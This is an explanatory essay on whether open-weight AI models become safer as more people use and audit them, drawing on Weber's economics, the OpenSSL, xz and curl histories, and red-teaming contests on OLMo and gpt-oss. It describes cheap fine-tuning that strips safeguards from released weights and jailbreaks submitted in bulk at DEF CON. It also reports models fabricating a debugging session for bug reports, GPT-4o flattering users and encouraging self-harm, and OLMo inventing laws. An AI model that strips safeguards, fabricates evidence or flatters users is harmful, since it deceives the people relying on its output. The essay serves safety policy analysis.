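# Do open-weight AI models get safer as more people use and audit them?

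## What "anti-rival" means and what an open-weight release gives away

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Well-known examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1. Supporters often argue that openness makes models safer because more people can examine a public model than a private one, so more of its faults are found and fixed.

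The argument comes from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley, put it in economic terms in the early 2000s. He wrote that some goods, which he called "anti-rival", become more valuable as more people use them, even when most of those people contribute nothing.

### Rival, non-rival and anti-rival goods

Economists classify goods by how one person's use affects other people's. A sandwich is rival, because whoever eats it leaves none for others. A street light is non-rival, because it serves the tenth passer-by as well as the first. *Open Source Projects as Voluntary Hierarchies*, Stalder's (2006) review of Weber's book, compares free software with a street light. A language is anti-rival, because each new speaker makes it more useful to existing speakers. *A third category*, a teaching page from the EU-funded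 project ATARCA, gives online games as another example, because they improve as more players join.

Excludability is separate from rivalry. A good is non-excludable when it is "prohibitively costly or impractical" to prevent people from using it (*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, 2026). Economists call goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable, such as street lights, public goods. People who can use the light without paying have little reason to pay. Someone who uses a shared good without contributing to it is a free rider, and if everyone did this, no one would put up street lights, which is why governments usually do.

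### Weber's argument about free riders

By this reasoning, Linux should not exist. It is a complete operating system that anyone may download and copy for free, and its developers wrote it largely without direct pay. Weber (2000), in *The Political Economy of Open Source Software*, considered an explanation from Rishab Aiyer Ghosh, who compared free software to a magic cooking pot. One cook puts in a chicken, another some carrots, and the pot copies the stew without limit, so everyone who contributed one ingredient gets a whole meal. Weber thought this explained only half the puzzle. Free riders do no damage, but a person who contributes nothing still eats as well as one who brings a chicken, so nobody has a reason to go first and the pot probably stays empty.

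Weber's answer was that software benefits from its free riders. He makes the argument around page 153 of his 2004 book *The Success of Open Source*, and P2P Foundation's *Anti-Rivalness of Free Software* reproduces the passage. His argument rests partly on compatibility. A fax machine is worth more to its owner when many other people have one, and an operating system is worth more when many other computers can exchange files with it.

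The other part is about debugging. Even a moderately complex program has far more paths through its code than any team of testers could try. Users happen upon those paths as they work. The more people run the program, the more likely it is that someone will run into any particular bug, and once people know about a bug they can fix it. In the book, Weber added that it also helps to have more different kinds of users, a point missing from the working paper. Variety matters because people who all use a program the same way keep testing the same path.

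Most free riders never give anything back, but they don't burden the project. A few report a bug out of frustration or ask for a feature. Weber concluded that "the system as a whole positively benefits from free riders" and wondered whether the term still made sense.

Weber's argument holds only if enough people do not free ride, a condition he states most plainly in the working paper. A core group has to write the program, read the bug reports and make the repairs. Weber expected large groups to produce such a core more readily than small ones, contrary to the usual view that large groups are bad at supplying shared goods. He reasoned that a large, mixed crowd is more likely to contain a few people with unusual interest and time to spare. In the book, he qualifies this with "all things being equal", in a passage that Leung (2006) copied into a set of reading notes.

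### Two claims under one word

Compatibility supports the claim that a good becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, while debugging supports the claim that the good itself improves. A fax machine is worth far more to its owner in a network of a million machines than in a network of ten, but the larger network doesn't make it jam less often.

A popular open-weight model gains much of the first kind of value. People write tutorials and compatible tools for it, and newcomers can find someone to ask for help. None of this makes the model less likely to help a criminal. Only the claim about quality concerns safety, and a large number of downloads is not in itself evidence for that claim.

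Other writers have also objected to using one word for both shared production and wider use. In a collection of definitions on the P2P Foundation's wiki, Mark Cooper reserves "anti-rival" for goods that become more valuable to others when their production is shared, and uses "inclusive" for goods that become more valuable when more people use them. Ignacio de Castro objects there that rivalry concerns use and has nothing directly to do with value. Cooper's terms fit the question of open-weight safety better than Weber's single one, because the safety argument depends on people who help produce a better model and gains little from people who only run the model.

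Safety also differs from ordinary software quality in who suffers from a fault. When a word processor crashes, it annoys the person using it, and that annoyance produces the bug reports Weber describes. When a model's refusals fail, the person who discovers this may be pleased, and the harm may fall on someone who has never used the model. In Weber's account, an extra user either helps a little or makes no difference, but an extra user of a capable model can do damage. The relevant quantity is therefore safety value, which is the harm prevented by a release and by what people learn from it, minus the harm the release makes possible.

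### What the download contains

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, unobserved, for as long as they like, and study its internal calculations. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the harmless example of retraining a general model on the lyrics of Stephen Sondheim's musicals until it writes in that style. It also mentions "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama without the original's safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters on what goes in and out, or bans on abusive accounts. The paper puts the cost of removing safeguards added after training at less than $200.

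Filters are even easier to remove, because they sit outside the model and a downloader can leave them out. Removing trained refusals takes some work, because they are part of the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them onerous. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. These are modified copies, meaning versions that someone other than the developer has altered and shared.

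Most developers withhold the training data, the code that processed it and the details of the training run. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more than the weights before it calls an AI system open source. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* summarises the Initiative's definition as covering datasets, code and parameters, so that anyone could build a substantially similar system. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, compare source code to a complete blueprint and weights to "only the finished artifact".

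The missing parts limit what outsiders can do about a flaw. Nobel and colleagues mention some chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text. Without the data, outsiders can only guess. With open weights, researchers can look inside the model, so Tan and colleagues overstate the limit when they write that outside researchers can only observe outputs. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. But looking inside a model is still far from enough to show which part of its training to change.

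The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to repair. An outsider who improves an open-source program can send the maintainers a "pull request", a proposed change that they can check and merge into the original for everyone's benefit. Intel and AMD routinely do this for the parts of Linux that support their chips. Nobel and colleagues argue that this can't be done with weights, because a contributor without access to the training data cannot predict how a change would affect the model. An outsider can instead make a separate modified copy, but has to redo the work when the developer releases a new version.

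Cost has the same effect. The weights are non-rival, but the computers that run them are rival. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) estimates that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and between 0.2 and 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt. Prices have changed since then, but the gap means that many people can afford to look for a model's flaws, while very few can afford to train it again without them.

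### How a hosted model differs

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or interface that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, filter requests, close accounts and quickly replace the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the company cannot take it back.

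This control weakens outsiders' access. Tan and colleagues point out that a company can monitor auditors who use its interface and revoke their access, and that the auditors often cannot tell which version of the model they are testing.

Hosted models can also benefit from Weber's debugging effect. Everyone who uses a hosted model uses it on the developer's computers, so the record of its failures collects in one place. Tan and colleagues note that for open-weight models this record is scattered among the many organisations that run them, and the models have less chance to improve from their failures. The P2P Foundation's wiki calls anti-rival goods "network goods" if an owner can fence them off and "symbiotic goods" if nobody can. A hosted model whose developer learns from its users is a network good. The safety case for open weights therefore requires an open-weight release to be safer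 than a hosted model that also has many users and perhaps some invited auditors. Various forms of partial access lie between the two.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models, which had improved quickly and become popular. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter now has more than 200 signatories, including Google and OpenAI.

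Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own systems, and two paragraphs make its safety argument. The signatories write that open-weight models let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine how the models behave, find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the models over time. They cite open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and they suggest that the safety of AI "may depend on giving more people the ability to test" and improve widely used models. This is Weber's argument about debugging, applied to safety instead of quality. The histories of OpenSSL, xz and curl offer evidence of how well "many eyes" have worked for software.

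The signatories also concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that openness lets many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They do not explain how a repair would reach the copies that are hard to trace.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27. He agreed with much of the letter, denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He rejected the letter's assertions, as he read them, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that defenders necessarily gain more than attackers when everyone has access to a capability. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable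 model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence against the same virus would take years to roll out even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions before release.

The two positions are closer than the publicity around them suggested. The signatories write that safety "may" depend on wider testing, and Amodei denies that safety "necessarily" benefits from it, so both can be right. When more testers help, and how much, remains an empirical question.

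Both sides have a financial interest in the debate, though that doesn't tell us who is right. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic makes its money from access to closed models. OpenAI's position is odder, since it also sells mostly closed models, yet it signed within days of Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which covered the two companies' joint warnings to policymakers. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the debate.

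### From a found flaw to a safer model

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if someone reports it to a person who can fix it, that person fixes it, and the people running copies of the model apply the fix. More users and auditors clearly help with finding flaws, but it is much less obvious that they help with the later steps.

Most of the reasons for looking at the later steps separately come from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and critics used ideas from computer security to argue for openness. They replied that those ideas make sense for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Where these conditions do not hold, disclosure does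 less good. They tentatively concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. Because they were writing about the publication of research in general, several years before today's models, their reasoning applies better to current open-weight releases than their conclusion does.

Independent auditors often discover a model's flaws. They are people or organizations outside the developer that test a model and can publish what they find. Many of them practise red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and for the deeper flaws of an open-weight model that usually means the original developer. The repair may be partial. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* gives some reasons: researchers often cannot locate the source of a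 failure inside a model, and some faults, such as bias, come from the training data and may be impossible to remove entirely.

Whether people install a fix depends on whether they want it. If a flaw lets a malicious web page take control of a model, honest users are the victims and have good reason to install a corrected version once they hear of it. If the flaw lets someone make the model explain how to build a weapon, a person who wants that explanation will keep the old version, and the developer cannot update that copy. An attack on ordinary software usually requires the victim to be running an unpatched copy, whereas someone misusing an open-weight model can run the unpatched copy themselves.

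Even if a model's flaws are never repaired, or the repairs are never adopted, what auditors learned may still be useful. Developers can apply it when they train their next model, and so can their competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that proprietary developers often adopt techniques and safety practices that originated with open-weight models. This benefit to later or other models is called carry-over. It is a benefit of research on the model and can be large even if that model never improves, but it does not make the released copies safer.

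Any finding might also help attackers as much as it helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe's best illustration comes from physical security. In 2003 a security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Publishing such a method was normal practice in computer security, but it helped burglars more than a software disclosure would have helped attackers because replacing the locks everywhere was so expensive.

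How much attackers gain also depends on what they could have learned or obtained anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. The idea is sound, but Shevlane and Dafoe had earlier noticed a weakness in it. If every developer assumes that a rival will soon publish something similar, each release looks harmless, but the releases together may not be. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

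The same questions apply to every case from OpenSSL to today's hosted models: who found the flaw, whether the report reached someone who could act on it, whether a fix existed, how many of the copies in use received it, and whether attackers benefited from the finding as much as defenders did.

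## Open-source software: OpenSSL, xz and curl

Weber's argument about debugging is a version of an older saying among programmers. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who began Linux. Raymond also wrote, in a longer version quoted by the law firm Nixon Peabody in *Open source software development does not ensure quick security fixes* (2020), that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, they will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be "obvious to someone".

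The longer form covers finding and fixing a flaw, but not reporting it or getting people to install the fix, probably because early Linux hardly had those problems. Its testers wrote to the same mailing list as its developers and were keen to install each new version. Raymond also recorded Torvalds's comment that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. If that is right, extra people help most with finding problems, where help is scarcest. The histories of OpenSSL, xz and curl support Torvalds's view until about 2025, but not after that.

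### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt its traffic. At the end of 2011 it gained a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. Robin Seggelmann, a German contributor, wrote the code, which didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory. The extra data could include passwords or the server's private encryption key.

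OpenSSL released the flawed code in March 2012, and the flaw stayed there for two years. Someone had reviewed the code before release, but The Register (2014) quoted Seggelmann as saying that the reviewer also failed to notice the missing check. After that, few people were available to check it again. According to Communications of the ACM, the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, sold consulting to cover the rest and had one full-time developer. Its co-founder, Steve Marquess, thought the project needed at least six. HuffPost reported that four people did most of the work, generally in their spare time, and could not afford a formal audit, which would have cost at least $100,000.

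OpenSSL had a vast number of users, but ordinary browsing could not have triggered the flaw, because a normal browser always states the true length of its message. Weber's argument works for faults that disrupt normal use. Many security flaws appear only when software receives input that only an attacker would send, so someone has to look for them. Safeguards on AI models are similar in this respect, since people who use a model to write emails rarely stumble on the prompt that makes it explain how to build a weapon.

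Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, eventually went looking and independently found the flaw in the spring of 2014. They were professionals doing their jobs rather than a crowd of users.

OpenSSL's developers released a corrected version on the day the news of Heartbleed came out. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed has anything changed* contrasts that speed with the two years in which nobody noticed the flaw. Most large sites installed the fix within days. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the web for the flaw that spring and found that about 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months later, even though the fix was free and protected whoever installed it. Sites also needed new encryption keys in case someone had already stolen the old ones, but only about a tenth of the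 vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within a month.

Marquess defended Raymond's saying on the ground that "the key part of that is 'enough eyes'". But if every missed flaw shows that too few people were looking, the law can never be proved wrong. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) covered a talk that year in which Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, put the point more usefully, saying of that period's damaging flaws that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". The number of people who could read a program's code is easy to count, but what matters is how many actually do, and very few read OpenSSL's.

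### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send it useful improvements. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz unpaid, had said publicly that he had little capacity left for it, and several accounts that may have belonged to the same attacker pressed him to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing xz's releases. In February 2024 one of those releases contained a backdoor, a hidden way in. Whoever held a particular secret key could have used it to run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in from a distance.

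Reading xz's public source code would probably not have revealed the malicious code. Jia Tan hid it in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases, which people seldom compare with the public code.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor about five weeks after its release. He was measuring performance on a test version of Debian Linux and noticed that SSH logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, told Debian's security team and then reported the backdoor to a public mailing list on March 29, 2024. The organisations that package Linux for users quickly returned to a clean version. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions, so few working servers ran it.

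This is the best single case for Raymond's law in open source. Freund had no role in xz and needed nobody's permission to examine it. He is also the kind of person Weber expected a large crowd to contain. But Freund said the discovery took a lot of coincidences. Without the half-second delay, the backdoor would probably have gone into the stable versions that companies run. Nobody knows how many less noticeable backdoors are still in place, so we can't judge from one lucky catch how often the crowd succeeds.

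xz was also open to its attacker. The same custom that lets a stranger improve a program let Jia Tan take over the releases. Open-weight models mostly lack this entrance, because outsiders cannot merge changes into a developer's weights. What keeps out their repairs keeps out their sabotage too, though strangers can still put a backdoor into a modified copy and share that. Someone who noticed such a model behaving oddly would also have a harder job than Freund, with no readable code to trace the fault to.

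### Counting contributors and bug hunters

Contributors can make software less secure without meaning to. In *Secure open source collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Raymond's law against the proverb about too many cooks. They used change records for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to compare each file's known vulnerabilities with who had changed it and how those people's work overlapped. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files with fewer. Files on which otherwise separate groups had worked were also more likely to contain one. Meneely and Williams took this second result as support for Raymond, presumably because groups that don't work together don't check each other's code.

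The 16-fold difference is a correlation, and the files themselves could explain it. Large, complicated, busy files need changes from more people and have more room for mistakes. People may also search them harder, which would raise the number of known flaws even if the real number were no higher. The study is also about people who edit code, while Raymond's claim is about people who read and test it. Extra editors could do harm even if extra testers do good.

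The better evidence on testers comes from bug bounties, in which an organisation pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the rewards from 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a site that passes reports from researchers to organisations. They compared the number of researchers in each bounty, h, with the number of flaws that the researchers found, B, and fitted a curve:

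B ∝ h^1.10

With an exponent of 1.10, twice as many researchers find about 2.14 times as many flaws, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean they find twice as many. But each researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same bounty program falls steeply with each success, faster than the rewards rise. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers bring different skills and ways of thinking, and can't easily acquire new ones once they have found the flaws those reveal. A bounty program therefore gains more from recruiting new researchers than from keeping its most successful ones. This agrees with Weber's point about variety.

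I wouldn't be right to read the exponent as a forecast of what happens when a given bounty doubles its crowd.

Well-known companies with large products attract more researchers and also have more flaws to find, which would produce a similar curve. The data also cover only reports that earned a reward, so they leave out invalid reports and the hours spent reading them. With those reservations, the study supports the law on discovery. Bounties with more researchers had proportionally more finds, or slightly more than that.

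Researchers' attention to a bounty fades, though. They found most bugs within weeks of its launch, and the rate of discovery then fell roughly as time to the power of −0.4, so when a bounty was ten times as old, the rate was about 40% of what it had been. New bounties also drew researchers away from old ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to every existing bounty. HackerOne gained a public bounty about every two months in those years, and developers release open-weight models far more often than that. An older model probably loses its auditors in the same way, even while many people still run it.

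### curl's bounty and the cost of reading reports

curl is a program and library that other software uses to move data across the internet. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost thirty years and, in *The pressure* (2026), puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From April 2019 it paid a bounty through HackerOne. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg credits the bounty with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for a little over $100,000 in rewards. By HuffPost's figure, that is roughly what OpenSSL would have had to pay for one formal audit.

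Assessing vulnerability reports was a bigger burden on curl than paying the rewards. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the process. Each report went privately to a security team of seven experienced maintainers, one of whom usually replied within an hour. Several of them then spent hours to days working out whether the claim was true. If it was, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch. In 2025 three or four reports came in each week, and most described no security problem.

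Many of the bad reports came from people who had asked a language model to find a flaw and passed on its output. Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe one. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the model had made up the debugging session meant to demonstrate it. More than 15% of reports in earlier years identified real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Stenberg closed the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for what he called "terror reporting".

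Weber's free riders do no damage because copying a program leaves no less of it for others. But each bug report takes an hour that a maintainer could have spent on another report, so even people who only want to help can crowd each other out. Maillart and colleagues had foreseen a mild form of this and suggested that organisations lower their rewards while overloaded, but curl stopped offering rewards altogether.

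It is hard to say whether that worked. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) confirms that the made-up reports had practically gone by spring, but the models had also become much better in the same months. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes. The share of real vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's spring post. By October every report in recent months had involved AI in some way. Finding bugs, which Torvalds had considered the harder step, had become the easy one, and nobody was paying for the reports.

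The new reports have also weakened the argument that having more researchers helps because they think differently. People who run the same few models over the same code tend to find the same things, and Stenberg's slides list duplicate reports among the project's problems. A hundred researchers using the same model are probably much less useful than a hundred who each work in their own way, as Maillart and colleagues had in mind.

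### A backlog of AI-found flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects, and it publishes a ledger of what became of the findings. Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger in November for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. His scathing review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that the ledger listed 217 of almost 38,000 findings as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers without a recorded fix.

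Garrity's sharpest point was that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and only 15 fixes, but that count of fixes is misleading, because maintainers patched about 200 flaws in those two months. Anthropic also keeps a dashboard that counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The dashboard's total was 421 in Garrity's own September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 629 in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures.

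| | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed, in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

Repairs lagged far behind reports. The 629 fixes on the dashboard covered about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, across 680 projects. Some of that gap was due to timing, since more than half of the unfixed reports were less than two months old. Even more possible flaws had not reached maintainers at all. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had produced over 29,000 candidates by October and that the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000. Findings had to be checked before anyone could start on a patch, and there were too few people to check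 them.

Not every unrepaired finding is dangerous. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck knew of 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and attackers had used two of them.

Anthropic responded to its own shortage with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to projects that ask for them. curl signed up and on November 5 received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one came with a patch that would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. Some of the other suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Two weeks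 later, 11 of the 41 real problems were still outstanding. Stenberg observed that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, and wondered whether curl should keep using the service if the findings remained so trivial.

Now that searching for flaws is cheap, reviewing the findings costs more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, the labour to review them came to $128,000, before any fixes. Reviewing is also the slow part for curl. Stenberg says it takes hours to days per report, while fixing a confirmed flaw is "usually quick".

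KIberblick suggests that checking flaws more thoroughly before reporting them would help. Its AI-assisted search found 120 flaws in 15 projects, and staff verified each one and attached a proof before reporting it. The projects have since fixed 80% of them. This is a small sample from a group describing its own work, but it is consistent with what Anthropic and Stenberg say about how time is spent.

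curl has tried to spread the load. Since October 26 it has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains. The hope is that strangers will help to assess the reports and check the fixes. The price is that attackers can read them too, and have slightly longer to use them before a fix comes out. Stenberg accepted this for minor flaws because the maintainers were close to their limit. More serious ones stay private.

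More people also seem to be helping with repairs. In *Daniel's week* for December 5, 2026, Stenberg wrote that more people had contributed code to curl that year than in any previous one, many of them for the first time and with confidence they got from AI. Weber expected large groups to produce such contributors. But Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work, and that same week he put off a new batch of 25 findings from OSS Scanner because a release was due. Other projects may not have a maintainer like Stenberg. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop work on it in April 2027, and in *Daniel's week* for October 16, 2026, Stenberg thought it unlikely that a new team would appear by then.

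### What worked, and the Linux Foundation's reading

The curl project responded well when someone reported a serious vulnerability in the autumn of 2026. The team rated it high severity, only the third such rating since 2021. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the next release would come out a few weeks early to fix it, and withheld the details until then. The project published the new version on October 14, along with fixes for three older versions for people who could not upgrade to the newest.

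Fixing the flaw in curl depended on three conditions. First, the reporter could reach someone with the authority to act. Second, there was one official version of curl, so a single repair could serve everyone downstream. Third, users wanted the update because the flaw endangered them, and they could install it easily because curl keeps its interface stable so that new versions don't break the software around it. OpenSSL and xz had the same advantages once someone had found the problem. Only the first condition depends on people, and it required a few people with time to spare rather than a large number.

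The Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other open-source projects, draws a more confident lesson from its own experience. It signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, and it argued in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that transparency "has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". It credits shared tools, transparent review, coordinated handling of vulnerabilities and a broad community of defenders, and says AI now needs the same practices.

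Some of this is fair. AI has found many flaws in closed software too, and Stenberg's slides include the line "Going proprietary is no fix". Nothing in the three histories shows that OpenSSL would have been safer with its code hidden, and Freund could hardly have traced the xz backdoor so fast in a closed program. But the histories don't show that open software is safer than closed software either, since none of them includes a comparison. Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Foundation had also persuaded large technology companies to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects, which suggests it thought transparency wasn't enough without paid work.

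The argument is weaker when extended to AI. Coordinated vulnerability handling ends with users installing the fix, but the Foundation concedes, as the letter did, that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control".

The post's argument is much stronger for the software around a model. It points out that an AI agent also includes a harness, the ordinary code that feeds the model information and carries out its actions, and guardrails that limit what the agent may do. People can read that code, report flaws to a maintainer and install patches, as they do with curl. The benefit goes to people who run agents for honest purposes, since anyone else can write a different harness.

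## Public red-teaming contests: OLMo in 2024 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025

OpenSSL had too few people looking for flaws. One way to avoid that shortage is to invite people to look and pay them for what they find, which organisers tried with open-weight models in two large contests. In August 2024, hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. A year later, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models.

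### OLMo at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the OLMo contest from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner on OLMo's safety, UL Research Institutes.

The organisers asked for flaws, which they defined as behaviour outside the developer's stated purpose for the model. That purpose was set out in the model card, a public document that also describes the model's performance. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious so that testers would have plenty to disprove. According to a prize winner's account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A tester had to show either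 that the model failed more often than the card allowed, which took more than a single bad answer, or that the card left out a hazardous use. The judges asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card.

This definition makes sense for a system that can answer the same question differently each time, but it was new to most of the hackers. Many submitted a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. The judges returned most reports at the first stage of review, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 awards for systematic failures. They stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks by the end of that day because testers could produce them in bulk.

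The small awards encouraged one security engineer to keep going despite frustration over early rejections. The engineer learned to gather proper evidence and earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid.

McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports, but the payments imply that it was at most 110. The engineer won two $500 awards, a $1,000 bonus, and enough other money for seven $50 awards. Everyone else won a total of $5,050, enough for 101 awards of $50. The real number was probably much lower, because at least one other tester won a larger prize.

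### Judging as the constraint

McGregor and colleagues described each report as a scientific argument that needed its own small peer review. The judges checked the evidence, sent comments and coached testers in person. They needed to know some law, and sometimes had to work out whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. On the second day they began to require reports in English, because they had trouble assessing answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. That rule discouraged multilingual tests, even though the CSET writer had won their first bounty with a conversation that moved between languages.

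McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could judge every submission only because the hackers had similar backgrounds. If they are right, a contest that recruits the varied crowd Weber and Maillart valued will also need judges with a wider range of expertise.

The judges also discovered a fault in their own set-up. The contest paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate model that detects harmful requests and answers. The judges expected anything WildGuard flagged to result in a refusal, but the software prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. Many of the reports depended on this set-up, so they did not necessarily apply to someone who had downloaded OLMo and connected the filter differently or left it out.

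The CSET writer won the prize for the best single report. The writer had asked OLMo about laws that do not exist and received confident summaries of them. The judges wanted 20 such prompts instead of the original eight, and then changed the model card to say OLMo was not suitable for legal advice. The Allen Institute already knew about this hazard. It had ruled out legal advice in another document, which the testers had not seen, but had not mentioned it on the card.

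### Reporting schemes since OLMo

Outside a contest, someone who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. Shayne Longpre, Avijit Ghosh and Sean McGregor, who worked on the OLMo paper, later helped study this problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI flaw-reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports.

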